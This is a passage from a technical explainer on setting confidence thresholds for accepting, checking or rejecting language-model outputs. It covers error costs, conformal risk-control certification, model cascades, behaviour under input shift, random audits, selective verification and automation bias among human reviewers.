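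A team can also leave the scores alone and move the cut-offs. Temperature and Platt scaling normally keep outputs in the same order, so they cannot change which combinations of coverage and selective risk are possible. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the two approaches on Laya, a decision model. Correcting the scores separately for each group of items and using one cut-off saved up to 0.028 per item, where one wrong accepted answer costs 1. Setting a separate cut-off for each group on the original scores saved the same amount. Corrected scores are easier to maintain if costs change often, because the new cut-offs can be calculated directly from the formulas.

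### Where the costs come from

The cost of a check includes the reviewer's wages and any delay. The cost of rejecting a correct output is usually the time someone spends finding the answer another way. The cost of an accepted error is the hardest to estimate, because the harm may appear much later or the organisation may never learn of it.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as the most that the organisation using the model would pay to avoid it. They estimate this price for a wrong medical diagnosis from American malpractice data. A lawsuit costs about $500,000, two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, about one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and about one in 100 is wrong. This gives

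$$\$500{,}000\times\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}}{\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx\$333$$

The calculation implies that only one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. It leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients because the hospital does not pay for it. A hospital that used $333 as *A* would therefore accept too many outputs from the patients' point of view. If a check costs $4, the accept cut-off is 0.988, but it would be 0.9988 if counting the harm to patients raised *A* tenfold. Few signals are accurate enough to distinguish between these cut-offs. Even GLiDE's well-calibrated probabilities were off by 2 percentage points on average, so a hospital that uses the higher cut-off may have to check every diagnosis.

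Telling a model what an error costs and letting it decide is unreliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for wrong answers and found that models' confidence hardly changed and that they kept answering even when declining would have been better. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four language models gave probabilities while reviewing computer code. Applying a cut-off to these probabilities led to greater losses when the models had been told that errors were ten times as costly than when they had been told that costs were equal. It therefore seems better to ask for the probability without mentioning costs and apply the cut-offs outside the model.

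### When nobody can state the costs

The cut-offs depend only on the ratios *A*/*V* and *R*/*V*, so nobody has to put a dollar value on an error. A manager can instead say how many checks would be worth doing to avoid accepting one wrong output, and how many to avoid rejecting one right output. Answers of 25 and 2.5 give the cut-offs in the example. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors already weigh harms in this way. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

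If people disagree about the cost ratios, a team can report results over a range of them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) reports results for five review costs, from 0.2 to 0.8 times the cost of an error. An answer with a 30% chance of being faulty goes to review if review costs 0.2 times as much as an error, but not if it costs 0.4 times as much.

Disagreement about the cost of an error often doesn't affect the policy. For the signal with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.07, the actions with the lowest expected cost are the same for any *A* between 8 and 400, if *R* and *V* stay at 10 and 4. Colleagues who cannot agree whether an error costs 50 or 200 can therefore use the same policy. They would have to settle a disagreement between 200 and 1,000, because at 1,000 the policy would also check the 700 most confident outputs.

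Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues propose BAS, a measure that averages a model's results over all possible cut-offs between answering and abstaining. An answer with stated confidence *s* scores *s* if it is right and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong, while never answering scores 0. A wrong answer therefore scores −1.4 at 90% confidence and −3.6 at 99%. On SimpleQA, recalibrating GPT-4o-mini's confidence with isotonic regression raised its average from −3.86 to 0.001. This prevented the losses from overconfidence but left the model with about the same score as one that never answers.

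The average includes an implicit judgement about costs, because half of the cut-offs it covers are appropriate only if accepting a wrong answer is less serious than losing a right one. A hospital would give those cut-offs little weight, and Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow the cut-offs to be weighted differently.

A team can also set a limit on selective risk, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, but a limit on the average error rate is looser than a cut-off for each output. Suppose the limit is 4% and the policy accepts 700 outputs that are 99% reliable. It could add 100 outputs that are 85% reliable and still have an error rate of 2.75%, even though, with the example's costs, each of those outputs costs 15 to accept and 4 to check.

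## Keeping errors among accepted outputs below a limit

A team can set a confidence threshold by marking a sample of outputs as right or wrong and taking the most lenient threshold that meets the limit on selective risk in that sample. Because this threshold only just passes, it leaves no margin for chance differences between the sample and new outputs, and it fails on new outputs about half the time. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this method with GPT-4 as a judge of which of two summaries people would prefer. It used 500 examples with known human preferences to find the most lenient threshold at which GPT-4 agreed with people at least 90% of the time. On new examples, agreement reached 90% in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

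*Conformal risk control* is a family of methods that add the missing margin. They work with any model and any confidence score, and most assume only that the marked outputs and future ones come from the same source. *Certifying* a threshold means using marked outputs to show that the error rate among outputs above it is within the limit, with a stated chance δ of being wrong.

### Scanning from strict to lenient

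In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applies the following procedure to a wide range of tasks. Let *a* be the limit on the error rate.

1. Score a set of outputs that people have marked right or wrong. Nobody should have used these outputs to build the score.
2. List the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient before looking at any errors.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the outputs that score above it and the errors among them. Calculate an upper limit that the true error rate stays below with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
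4. If this upper limit is at most *a*, the threshold passes. Move on to the next, more lenient one.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If the first candidate fails, accept nothing.

The simplest upper limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* outputs score above the threshold and a share *r* of them are wrong, then

$$\text{upper limit}=r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

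Suppose 500 outputs score above a threshold, 20 of them (4%) are wrong, and δ is 0.1. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.04 + √(2.996/1000) ≈ 0.095, so these outputs support a 10% limit but not a 9% one.

Stopping at the first failure keeps the overall chance of a mistake at or below δ. Each test has a chance of up to δ of passing a threshold that is too lenient, so a team that ran 100 separate tests and kept the most lenient pass could be wrong much more often. The scan can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many candidates follow.

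Salem and colleagues test 100 thresholds, continuing even when one fails, and keep the most lenient one that passes. They set δ at 5%, but with one of their models the error rate on test questions exceeded the limit in 11% of trials. They attribute this to the small number of marked examples. Continuing to test after a failure may also have contributed, as may chance variation in the test questions.

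The scan also needs a sensible starting point. With a limit of 10% and δ at 0.1, a threshold with fewer than 150 outputs above it cannot pass under the Hoeffding formula, even if all of them are right. Kotte includes every threshold with at least 20 outputs above it. At 20 outputs, the margin alone is 27 percentage points, so a scan that starts there fails at once. Some of the failures in Kotte's tests may therefore be due more to the starting point than to the outputs. A team can avoid this by counting the outputs above each threshold and starting where there are enough, as long as it does not look at the errors first.

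### Tighter bounds and the rule of three

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable errors possible, which makes it cautious when errors are rare. Other bounds give lower upper limits for the same 20 errors in 500 outputs:

| Bound | How it works | Upper limit at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Uses only the number of outputs and the average error | 9.5% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Also uses how much the errors vary in the sample | 7.5% |
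| Exact binomial | Finds the highest error rate at which 20 or fewer errors would still have a 10% chance | 5.4% |

Jung and colleagues use the exact binomial bound, which requires every output to be either right or wrong. The other two bounds are looser, but they also work for partial scores, such as the share of a form's fields that a model filled in correctly. There is little reason to use them for right-or-wrong outputs, since here they would nearly double the smallest error limit a team could support.

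When the sample contains no errors, the exact calculation is short. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

By the *rule of three*, a team needs about 300 accepted outputs with no errors to support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. If one output is wrong, it needs about 470. With Hoeffding's formula, it would need more than 18,000 even with no errors. Salem and colleagues apply the rule to their own experiments and note that a method that never exceeded the limit in 500 trials could still exceed it in up to 0.6% of trials.

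Strict limits are therefore expensive to support. Human review cost $0.63 to $0.83 per note in the care-facility study, so marking 300 notes at that rate would cost about $190 to $250. A limit of 0.1% would require marking 3,000 notes, which would cost ten times as much. These figures count only outputs above the threshold, so if only half of a random sample is above it, a team has to mark twice as many.

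### The smallest share that a policy must hold back

More marked outputs cannot help if the model makes too many errors for the limit. Let *m* be the error rate among all outputs and *c* the coverage. If the policy meets the limit, wrong accepted outputs make up at most *ac* of all outputs. The outputs it does not accept make up 1 − *c*, and at worst every one of them is wrong. So

$$m\le ac+(1-c)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-c\ge\frac{m-a}{1-a}$$

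Kotte gives the example of a model with 72 billion parameters that extracts the names of people, places and organisations from news reports. Its average error is 0.24, so with a limit of 0.10, any policy has to withhold or check at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of the outputs. If 240 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, holding back 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 errors among 844 accepted outputs, which is just under 10%. A model with 3 billion parameters has an average error of 0.42 on the same task, which raises the minimum to 35.6%.

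A policy holds back the minimum share of outputs only if every output it holds back is wrong, and real signals don't separate right from wrong that well. GLiDE got 18.5% of its answers wrong, and a cut-off of 0.9 lowered the error rate to 2.6% by holding back 44% of the answers. A perfect signal could have reached 2.6% by holding back 16%. The difference of 28 percentage points is due to imperfect sorting, and a better signal could reduce it.

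Calculating the minimum share of outputs to check requires only an estimate of *m*, so it is a good first step. If a hospital can check only 10% of its records and the minimum is 36%, no choice of threshold will keep errors below the limit, and the hospital needs a better model or a looser limit.

### Kotte's tests

Kotte's tests, from June 2026, show how often certification succeeds in practice across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit. The six open-weight models have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the limits run from 5% to 20%. The eight datasets involve extracting names, filling in structured records, answering questions and choosing among options.

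51 of the 716 combinations passed with the Hoeffding bound, 72 with the Bernstein bound, and 80 (11.2%) with a method based on betting. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each output in turn that the error rate is below the limit. At a limit of 10% and the largest permitted bet, each correct output raises the stake by 5% and each wrong one cuts it by 45%. The threshold passes if the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 10 here. If the true error rate were at or above the limit, the stake would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 10 would be at most 10%.

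None of the thresholds that passed let the error rate exceed its limit on the test data. When Kotte repeated the tests with five different splits, only one of the 409 thresholds certified by betting went over its limit. Setting δ to 0.1 allows up to a tenth to fail, so the bounds are more cautious than they need to be.

Most combinations failed because the models made too many errors. For the five smaller models, the average error was 3% on structured records but between 33% and 80% on the other datasets. No structured records had to be held back. On the hardest set of questions, where the average error was 80%, nothing passed even at a limit of 20%. With the limit at 40%, which is too high for most uses without further checking, the best bound passed 28% of the combinations for extracting names, 19% for choosing among options and 13% for answering questions.

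Better confidence scores did little to change this. Kotte combined several scores into one, which ranked outputs slightly better on average, but no combined score passed where every individual score had failed. Certification mostly tests whether the model is already good enough for the limit. The models tested were fairly small or old, and current ones would have much lower error rates on the same datasets, so the 11.2% is a poor guide to how often a team would succeed today.

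### Average and high-probability guarantees

The scan gives a *high-probability* guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold chosen from the marked sample has a true error rate within the limit. Otherwise, the threshold is too lenient, and the team keeps using it until something reveals the problem.

Jung and colleagues combined the scan with the exact binomial bound and a series of three judges. In the test with summaries, this raised the share of splits that reached 90% agreement from 47.5% to 90.8%, meeting the 90% guaranteed by δ = 0.1. Coverage was 55.7%, only slightly below the 57.7% for GPT-4 with the uncorrected threshold. Accepting every judgment with a stated probability of at least 0.9, as if GPT-4 were perfectly calibrated, covered 89.6% of the examples but reached the target in only 42% of splits. *COIN* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for a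 single model that answers questions. It uses an upper confidence bound to find the highest uncertainty score at which the system may release an answer.

An *average* guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate averaged over all the marked samples a team might have drawn, so thresholds that are too lenient can offset others that are too strict. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, propose a very simple condition for this. If *n* marked outputs score above a threshold and *e* of them are wrong, the threshold qualifies when

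$$e+1\le an$$

The method uses the most lenient threshold that meets the condition. With 20 errors in 500 outputs, the condition is met for any limit of 4.2% or higher, compared with 5.4% for the exact binomial bound. With no errors, 100 outputs are enough for a limit of 1%, whereas the rule of three requires 300.

The looser condition lets more correct answers through. On general knowledge questions with a limit of 5%, Wang and colleagues kept 72% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 62% using the exact binomial bound. The Hoeffding bound gave no usable threshold. But the average error rate was often very close to the limit, at 4.97% for one model with a limit of 5%, so many of the individual samples must have led to error rates above 5%. A company that routes outputs for hundreds of clients might accept that, but a hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for years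 has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

The average guarantee itself is also in some doubt. Wang and colleagues state that it holds for any confidence score and any sample size. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, point out that the standard theorem for conformal risk control does not apply here. The theorem requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold becomes more lenient, but accepting another wrong output makes the condition harder to meet and accepting another right one makes it easier. Lin and Dong therefore claim only that their own version of the method approaches the limit as the sample grows.

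Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong whatever their score, and the limit is 10%. There is about an 11% chance that the ten marked outputs with the highest scores are all right. If they are, the condition is met and the system accepts new outputs with scores in that range, 20% of which are wrong. Because this error rate holds whenever the system accepts anything, the average over accepted outputs is also 20%. A high-probability method can make the same mistake, but with a chance of at most δ. The average condition is therefore safest when a team already knows that the score separates right outputs from wrong ones and has many marked outputs above the threshold.

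### Guarantees for each group

A system can keep its overall error rate within the limit and still work badly for some groups. Suppose a policy accepts 900 answers to easy questions, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 answers to hard ones, of which 40% are wrong. The overall error rate is 8.5%, which meets a limit of 10%, but the system is unreliable for anyone who asks hard questions.

A single threshold can also fail when the mix of groups changes. Salem and colleagues set one for Qwen3-4B on school science questions, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and a 10% limit on the error rate among accepted outputs. When they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. When they used a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it did not exceed the limit in any trial. If the error rate among accepted outputs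 is below 10% in every group, it is below 10% in any mix of those groups.

In that test, a question counted as hard if Qwen's own confidence on it was low, which could have exaggerated the effect. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials, compared with 2% for the separate thresholds.

Their full method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as hard science questions within all science questions within all questions. It tries the threshold for the most specific group first, then the threshold for a broader group if the output does not pass. To keep the total chance of a bad threshold at δ, it tests each of *k* groups at δ/*k*. Without any change in the mix, this lowered Qwen's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% and the error rate among accepted answers from 7.0% to 1.8%. Since the limit was 10%, the method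 accepted far fewer answers than it could have.

Guaranteeing the limit for each group separately also requires marking more outputs. With five groups, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence overall, each group needs about 460 accepted outputs without an error, or 2,300 in total, compared with 300 for a single guarantee covering all outputs. It is therefore sensible to set separate guarantees only for the few groups where a failure would matter most, such as children's doses in a set of prescriptions.

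### Cascades of models

A *cascade* sends a question to a second model if the first model's answer scores below a threshold. The second model has its own threshold. Setting the two separately does not work, because the second model receives only the questions that were difficult for the first. A threshold that is safe for the second model on all questions may be too lenient for these. When Wang and colleagues tested thresholds set separately, errors among the whole system's accepted outputs exceeded the limit. Their method instead chooses both thresholds together, applying the counting condition to the system's combined errors and acceptances.

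The cascade used Qwen2.5-3B first and Llama-3.1-8B second, with a 5% limit on errors among accepted answers. It accepted 33.9% of answers on a set of common-sense questions, while Qwen alone accepted 20.3% and Llama alone 33.4%. The cascade therefore accepted only slightly more than Llama alone, though Qwen handled about half of the accepted answers with less computation.

Jung and colleagues report larger savings. When judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. A cascade of three weaker judges reached 80.3% on the 68.3% of cases it decided, at 12.6% of GPT-4's cost. The models and prices date from 2024, but the result shows that weaker judges can be more accurate than a stronger one if they decide only the cases where their confidence is high.

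A cascade method from November 2026 limits a different quantity. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide a total error budget among three models. Each model's share limits its wrong accepted answers as a fraction of all questions, including those it never sees or declines to answer. Because at most one model's answer is accepted for each question, these fractions add up to the total for the system, and a failed test shows which model used too much of the budget. The test for each model is

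$$\frac{\text{wrong accepted answers}+1}{\text{marked questions}+1}\le\text{the model's share of the budget}$$

The guarantee holds on average and gives little information about any particular accepted answer. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model accepts 10 of 100 answers and gets two of them wrong. The two errors are only 2% of all questions but 20% of accepted answers, which is the model's selective risk. If all three models decline, the system still returns their most confident answer, and errors in these answers do not count toward the error limit.

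The main tests used a total error budget of 45%, which is too loose to show much. The middle model alone was wrong on 13% to 31% of questions, depending on the dataset, so it would have met the limit without any thresholds. It was also more accurate than the cascade on all three datasets and cost less. On a broad set of exam questions, the cascade failed certification at an error budget of 30%.

The guarantees differ as follows:

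| Work | What it limits | Type of guarantee | Applies to | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Error rate among accepted outputs | High-probability | Whole population | One or a cascade |
| *COIN* | Error rate among accepted outputs | High-probability | Whole population | One |
| Wang and colleagues | Error rate among accepted outputs | Average | Whole population | One or a cascade |
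| Salem and colleagues | Error rate among accepted outputs | High-probability | Every group at once | One |
| Sun and colleagues | Wrong accepted outputs as a share of all questions | Average | Whole population | A cascade |

### When the inputs change

All of these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the marked ones. To test what happens when they don't, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example from news reports to social media posts. With a limit of 10%, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded it in 14 of 16 transfers.

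The new datasets were a severe test because the models' average error on them was between 40% and 84%. Any policy that met the limit would have had to hold back at least 33% to 82% of the outputs. Smaller changes also caused failures. When Kotte set thresholds on the earlier part of a dataset and tested them on the later part, the error rate exceeded the limit for 15 of the 25 thresholds.

A new prompt can also invalidate a threshold, as Kim and Kang's results suggested. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B using a standard prompt and then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among accepted answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A more formal wording of the prompt had almost no effect. Setting a new threshold on answers to the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

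Salem and colleagues also measured how many marked examples it takes to set a new threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, 25 marked examples were too few to accept any outputs at an error limit of 10%. Coverage was 28% with 50 examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

Errors in the marking can make the threshold too strict. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the marks, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9%, and the error rate among accepted answers fell almost to zero. Most of the model's answers were right, so most of the reversed marks made right answers look wrong, and only very strict thresholds appeared to meet the limit. In the radiation oncology study, about 7.5% of the reference data did not match the reviewed values. A hospital that used such data to choose a threshold for a 5% error limit might accept almost nothing, even from an excellent model. Mistakes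 that mostly mark wrong outputs as right would be more dangerous, because they would make the threshold too lenient.

When inputs change, a threshold that adjusts after each output may still fail to keep errors below the limit. Kotte tried seven versions with different step sizes, and each exceeded the limit on 14 of the 16 transfers. The comparison may be unfair, because in Kotte's update rule too many errors lower the threshold, which lets more outputs through.

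Kotte also proved a more general result. If a system receives feedback on whether an output was right only when it releases that output, and the inputs can change in any way, then no method that ever releases anything can guarantee that errors will always stay within the limit. This is because a decline in the quality of its outputs shows up only after it has released some bad ones.

A monitor that also received feedback on whether the withheld outputs were right stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers. On other data where the limit was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of the outputs. But it needs feedback on every output, which is practical only where the correct answers become known anyway, as with short-term forecasts. If people have to determine them, the hospital still has to check every output.

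### Selective Strong Verification

Kiyani and colleagues propose a compromise called Selective Strong Verification, which pays for the truth about only some outputs. It uses the two thresholds that their theorem recommends, but moves them as results come in. For each output, the system does the following:

1. A cheap check gives the output a score.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system normally accepts the output. If it is below the lower threshold, the system normally rejects it. In between, a costly check decides.
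3. With a small probability, the system sends an output to the costly check even though its score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one.
4. After each costly check, the system adjusts the thresholds. When it accepts or rejects an output without a costly check, the thresholds stay where they are.

The user sets targets for the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. Let *F* be the target for false acceptances, η the step size and *q* the probability with which an output with that score gets a costly check. Whenever a costly check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold *t* changes to

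$$t+\eta\,\frac{I-F}{q}$$

where *I* is 1 if the output scored above *t* and 0 otherwise. Suppose *F* is 0.15, η is 0.01 and the system checks one in ten of its confident decisions. A wrong output above the upper threshold raises that threshold by 0.01 × 0.85/0.1 = 0.085. A wrong output between the thresholds, where the system checks everything, lowers it by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. Dividing by *q* makes up for the nine in ten confident decisions that nobody checks. The two movements balance when 15% of wrong outputs score above the threshold. The lower threshold moves in a similar way when a costly check finds a right output.

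The random checks are essential because the model may begin to make a new kind of error that still receives high scores. Without random checks, the system would accept these outputs without ever detecting the errors. If nearly every score were above the upper threshold, the system would stop learning altogether while the errors continued.

The targets concern different rates from selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted outputs. If 30% of outputs are wrong and the system accepts 15% of those, 4.5% of all outputs are both wrong and accepted. With coverage of 60%, selective risk is 7.5%, but it would be higher if the model got worse or coverage fell. A team that has promised a certain selective risk would need to track it separately.

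Kiyani and colleagues prove that the method stays close to its targets however the inputs change. After *N* wrong outputs, the false acceptance rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than *F* plus

$$\frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}}+\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq}$$

Here *q* is the lowest probability of a random check. The first term reflects the time the threshold takes to reach the right value, and the other two reflect the uncertainty from checking only some outputs. With the settings above and δ at 0.1, the extra amount is about 40 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs, and falls below 3 points only after about 100,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a small organisation. In the experiments, the method did much better than the guarantee, and its error rates settled near their targets of 15%.

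The guarantee also applies only to the average over all outputs so far. One period can have many false acceptances if other periods have few, and the guarantee does not cover each group separately.

### Savings on Sudoku and mathematics

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposes one digit at a time. A single wrong digit usually makes the puzzle impossible to finish, so the system has to catch errors before it continues.

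| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both targets at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Costly check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With both error targets at 1%, the method solved 43.1% of the puzzles using 2.87 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. Checking every digit solved 44.2% but took 5.32 of these checks per puzzle, so the method used 46% fewer. Accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points when the number of checks per puzzle went from zero to 1.24, but by only 1.1 points when it went from 2.87 to 5.32. Tightening the targets from 1% to 0.1% added 0.44 checks per puzzle and did not increase the number of puzzles solved.

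The method reduced intensive checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems. It used 29% fewer than when it checked every answer (2 per problem instead of 2.8), but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%. The lighter check was worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on these problems, so accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of intensive checks.

In both experiments the costly check was always right. A human reviewer would miss some errors, and each miss would leave the upper threshold too low.

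### Random audits of accepted outputs

Random checks can also serve as an *audit* of a fixed threshold, to detect when it has stopped working. Suppose a hospital accepts 1,000 extracted doses a day, of which 2% are normally wrong, and a pharmacist checks a random 20 of the 1,000. If three or more of the 20 are wrong, the hospital stops accepting doses unchecked and sets a new threshold.

At the normal error rate, this alarm goes off by chance on 0.7% of days. If the error rate jumps to 10%, it goes off on 32% of days, so the hospital notices after about three days on average, having accepted around 300 wrong doses. Checking 60 doses a day and setting the alarm at five errors gives the same rate of false alarms but detects the jump on 73% of days. The size of the audit therefore depends mostly on how many wrong doses the hospital can tolerate accepting before it notices a problem.

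Smaller changes take longer to notice. By the rule of three, 20 audited doses a day can support a limit of 1% only after 15 days without an error. A slow rise from 1% to 2% could go on for weeks before the audit clearly showed it.

The pharmacist has to choose the doses at random, including those with the highest scores. Checking only accepted doses near the threshold would find more errors per hour but would miss new kinds of error in high-scoring doses. The hospital can sample doubtful doses more heavily if it divides each error by the probability that the dose would be checked, as Selective Strong Verification does. If the pharmacist checks one dose in 50 in one group and one in five in another, each error found in the first group counts as 50 errors and each error found in the second counts as five.

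## What checking achieves when reviewers' time is limited

In the tests of Selective Strong Verification, the resource-intensive check was always correct and available. In practice, checks miss errors and sometimes make correct answers worse, and a person with limited time usually does the final check.

### From a search to a person

A system normally runs simple automated checks before it takes up anyone's time. For example, GPT-4o wrongly extracted a dose of 25 mg a day from "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day". Any check on this dose can pass it, correct it, reject it or leave it for the next check.

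*Retrieval* is a search for evidence the model did not have. Here a program could look up the drug's tablet strengths. If the drug comes only in 100 mg tablets, half a tablet is 50 mg, and the program can correct the dose. If 50 mg tablets also exist, the line is still ambiguous. Retrieval also repeats any mistake in the source, and finding nothing does not show that a statement is false.

A stronger model can read the line and explain what looks wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A model that checks a discharge summary might also overlook a drug missing from the list. Litvak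 did not count false alarms, and pooling many systems could leave a person with a long list of them to dismiss. The checking model may also share the errors of the model it checks.

The system can check an answer by having the same model attempt the task again. If the two answers match, the system can accept the output. If they differ, the second answer may be a correction, but the system still has to choose between them. This check misses any error that the model repeats.

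A person can do things that the other checks cannot, such as phoning the clinic that wrote the prescription, and can withhold the dose if nobody there knows the answer. But people are slow, and seeing the model's output influences their judgement.

### SEVRA

Another attempt is worth its cost only if it is likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. SEVRA, a system that Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, describe, tries to predict when this will happen:

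1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempts a problem and may write up to 4,096 tokens.
2. A classifier called a gate estimates the chance that verification would repair the answer. It uses signs such as whether the model finished or ran out of tokens.
3. If the estimate is below a cut-off, SEVRA accepts the answer. Otherwise, the same model has to carry out at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem. It keeps the answer if the checks pass and repairs it if they fail.

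Dip and colleagues developed the gate on 2,000 mathematics problems, recording whether verification had fixed or broken each answer. The gate chooses only between accepting and verifying. For comparison, they also tested asking the model to continue its attempt, taking several fresh samples, and allowing a longer first attempt. The results for MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, were:

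| Policy | Accuracy | Right answers made wrong, as a share of all problems | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first attempt | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Continue every attempt | 72.0% | 3.6% | 8,007 |
| Continue selected attempts | 73.6% | 1.7% | 7,064 |
| Verify every attempt | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Verify selected attempts (SEVRA) | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| Allow 8,192 tokens at the start | 76.0% | no second call | 5,124 |

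SEVRA verified 48.2% of the answers. The figures imply that it repaired 18.3% of the problems, against 18.7% for verifying everything, so it kept nearly all the repairs and avoided more than half of the harmful changes. But a longer first attempt was about as accurate and used 28% fewer tokens. The model had run out of tokens on 45.4% of its first attempts, and the gate mostly detected those. A gate that used only simple signs, without reading the answer, reached 75.9%. Dip and colleagues therefore advise setting the token limit first, then adding selective verification where an organisation needs explicit checks or wants to limit harmful changes.

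Verification did much less for answers that the model had finished. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the model ran out of tokens on only 38 of 1,319 attempts. Verifying every answer raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8% to 52.6% but lowered it on the rest from 95.7% to 94.6%, so overall accuracy stayed at 93.4%. SEVRA verified 3.0% of the answers and raised overall accuracy to 94.5%.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Sampling five answers and taking the most common one instead raised it to 78.4%, but used about five times as many tokens. Choosing the right answer whenever it was among the five would have raised accuracy to 85.2%, so on 6.8% of questions the right answer was sampled but not chosen.

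RASER, which Dip and colleagues cite, applies the same idea to retrieval. Given an answer based on one search, it predicts whether a more resource-intensive series of searches is worthwhile.

### How well people catch a model's errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. It limits what a human check can achieve, even when the reviewer knows that the model makes mistakes.

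Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model, an early version of GPT, was usually but not always right, and they could question it freely. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every initial answer.

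The participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong. Judging by their overall score, they were right on about 82% of the rest. As a check, they therefore accepted 62% of the wrong answers and rejected 18% of the right ones. In the earlier example, accepting an error means a loss of 100 and rejecting a right answer a loss of 10. Such a check would reduce the expected loss by at most 1.8, less than half of the 4 that checking adds. Specialists would presumably do better, since Recchia and colleagues chose questions that would be hard for non-specialists.

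Expertise does not remove the problem, however. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done alone.

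*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language model. A language model's fluent explanations might be more persuasive, or might give a careful reader more to test.

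*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. It finds that explanations do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A reviewer probably benefits more from seeing the original prescription line next to the extracted dose than from reading the model's explanation.

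### What the reviewer sees first

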